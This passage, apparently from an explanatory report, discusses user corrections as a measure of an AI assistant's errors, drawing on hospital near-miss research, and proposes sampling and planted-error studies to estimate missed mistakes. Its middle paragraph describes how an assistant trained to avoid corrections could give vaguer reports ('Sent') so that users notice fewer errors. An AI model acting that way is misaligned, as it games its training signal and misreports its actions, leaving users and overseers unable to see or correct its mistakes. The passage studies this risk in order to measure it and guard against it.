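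This signal misses errors that nobody notices. In hospitals, it captures mistakes that clinicians correct before they reach the patient. Spector and colleagues argue that these corrected mistakes are still useful because they have the same causes as errors that do reach patients and are up to 100 times as common. Their argument may not hold for an assistant's near-miss guesses, which users tend to overlook. Garrod and colleagues found little evidence even on how clinicians notice their own mistakes.

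When users correct an assistant less often, it may be making fewer mistakes, or they may be noticing fewer of them. Suppose an assistant makes 100 mistakes and reports each action in full, as in "Sent to Alex Kumar in legal", and users correct 80 of them. If an update shortens the report to "Sent", users might correct only 20 of the same 100 mistakes, and the assistant would appear to have improved. Training the assistant to avoid corrections could reward vague reports.

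The developer could find some of the missing errors by asking users about a random sample of actions, including ones nobody corrected. Later events can also reveal errors, such as a reply saying "I don't think this was meant for me" or a user restoring a file weeks after it was deleted.

To estimate how many errors users miss, researchers could plant wrong recipients in practice tasks and measure what share volunteers correct. If volunteers correct 40%, then 80 confirmed corrections in ordinary use suggest about 200 mistakes in total. The true number would be higher if volunteers check more carefully than they do at work, as they may when they know they are in a study.
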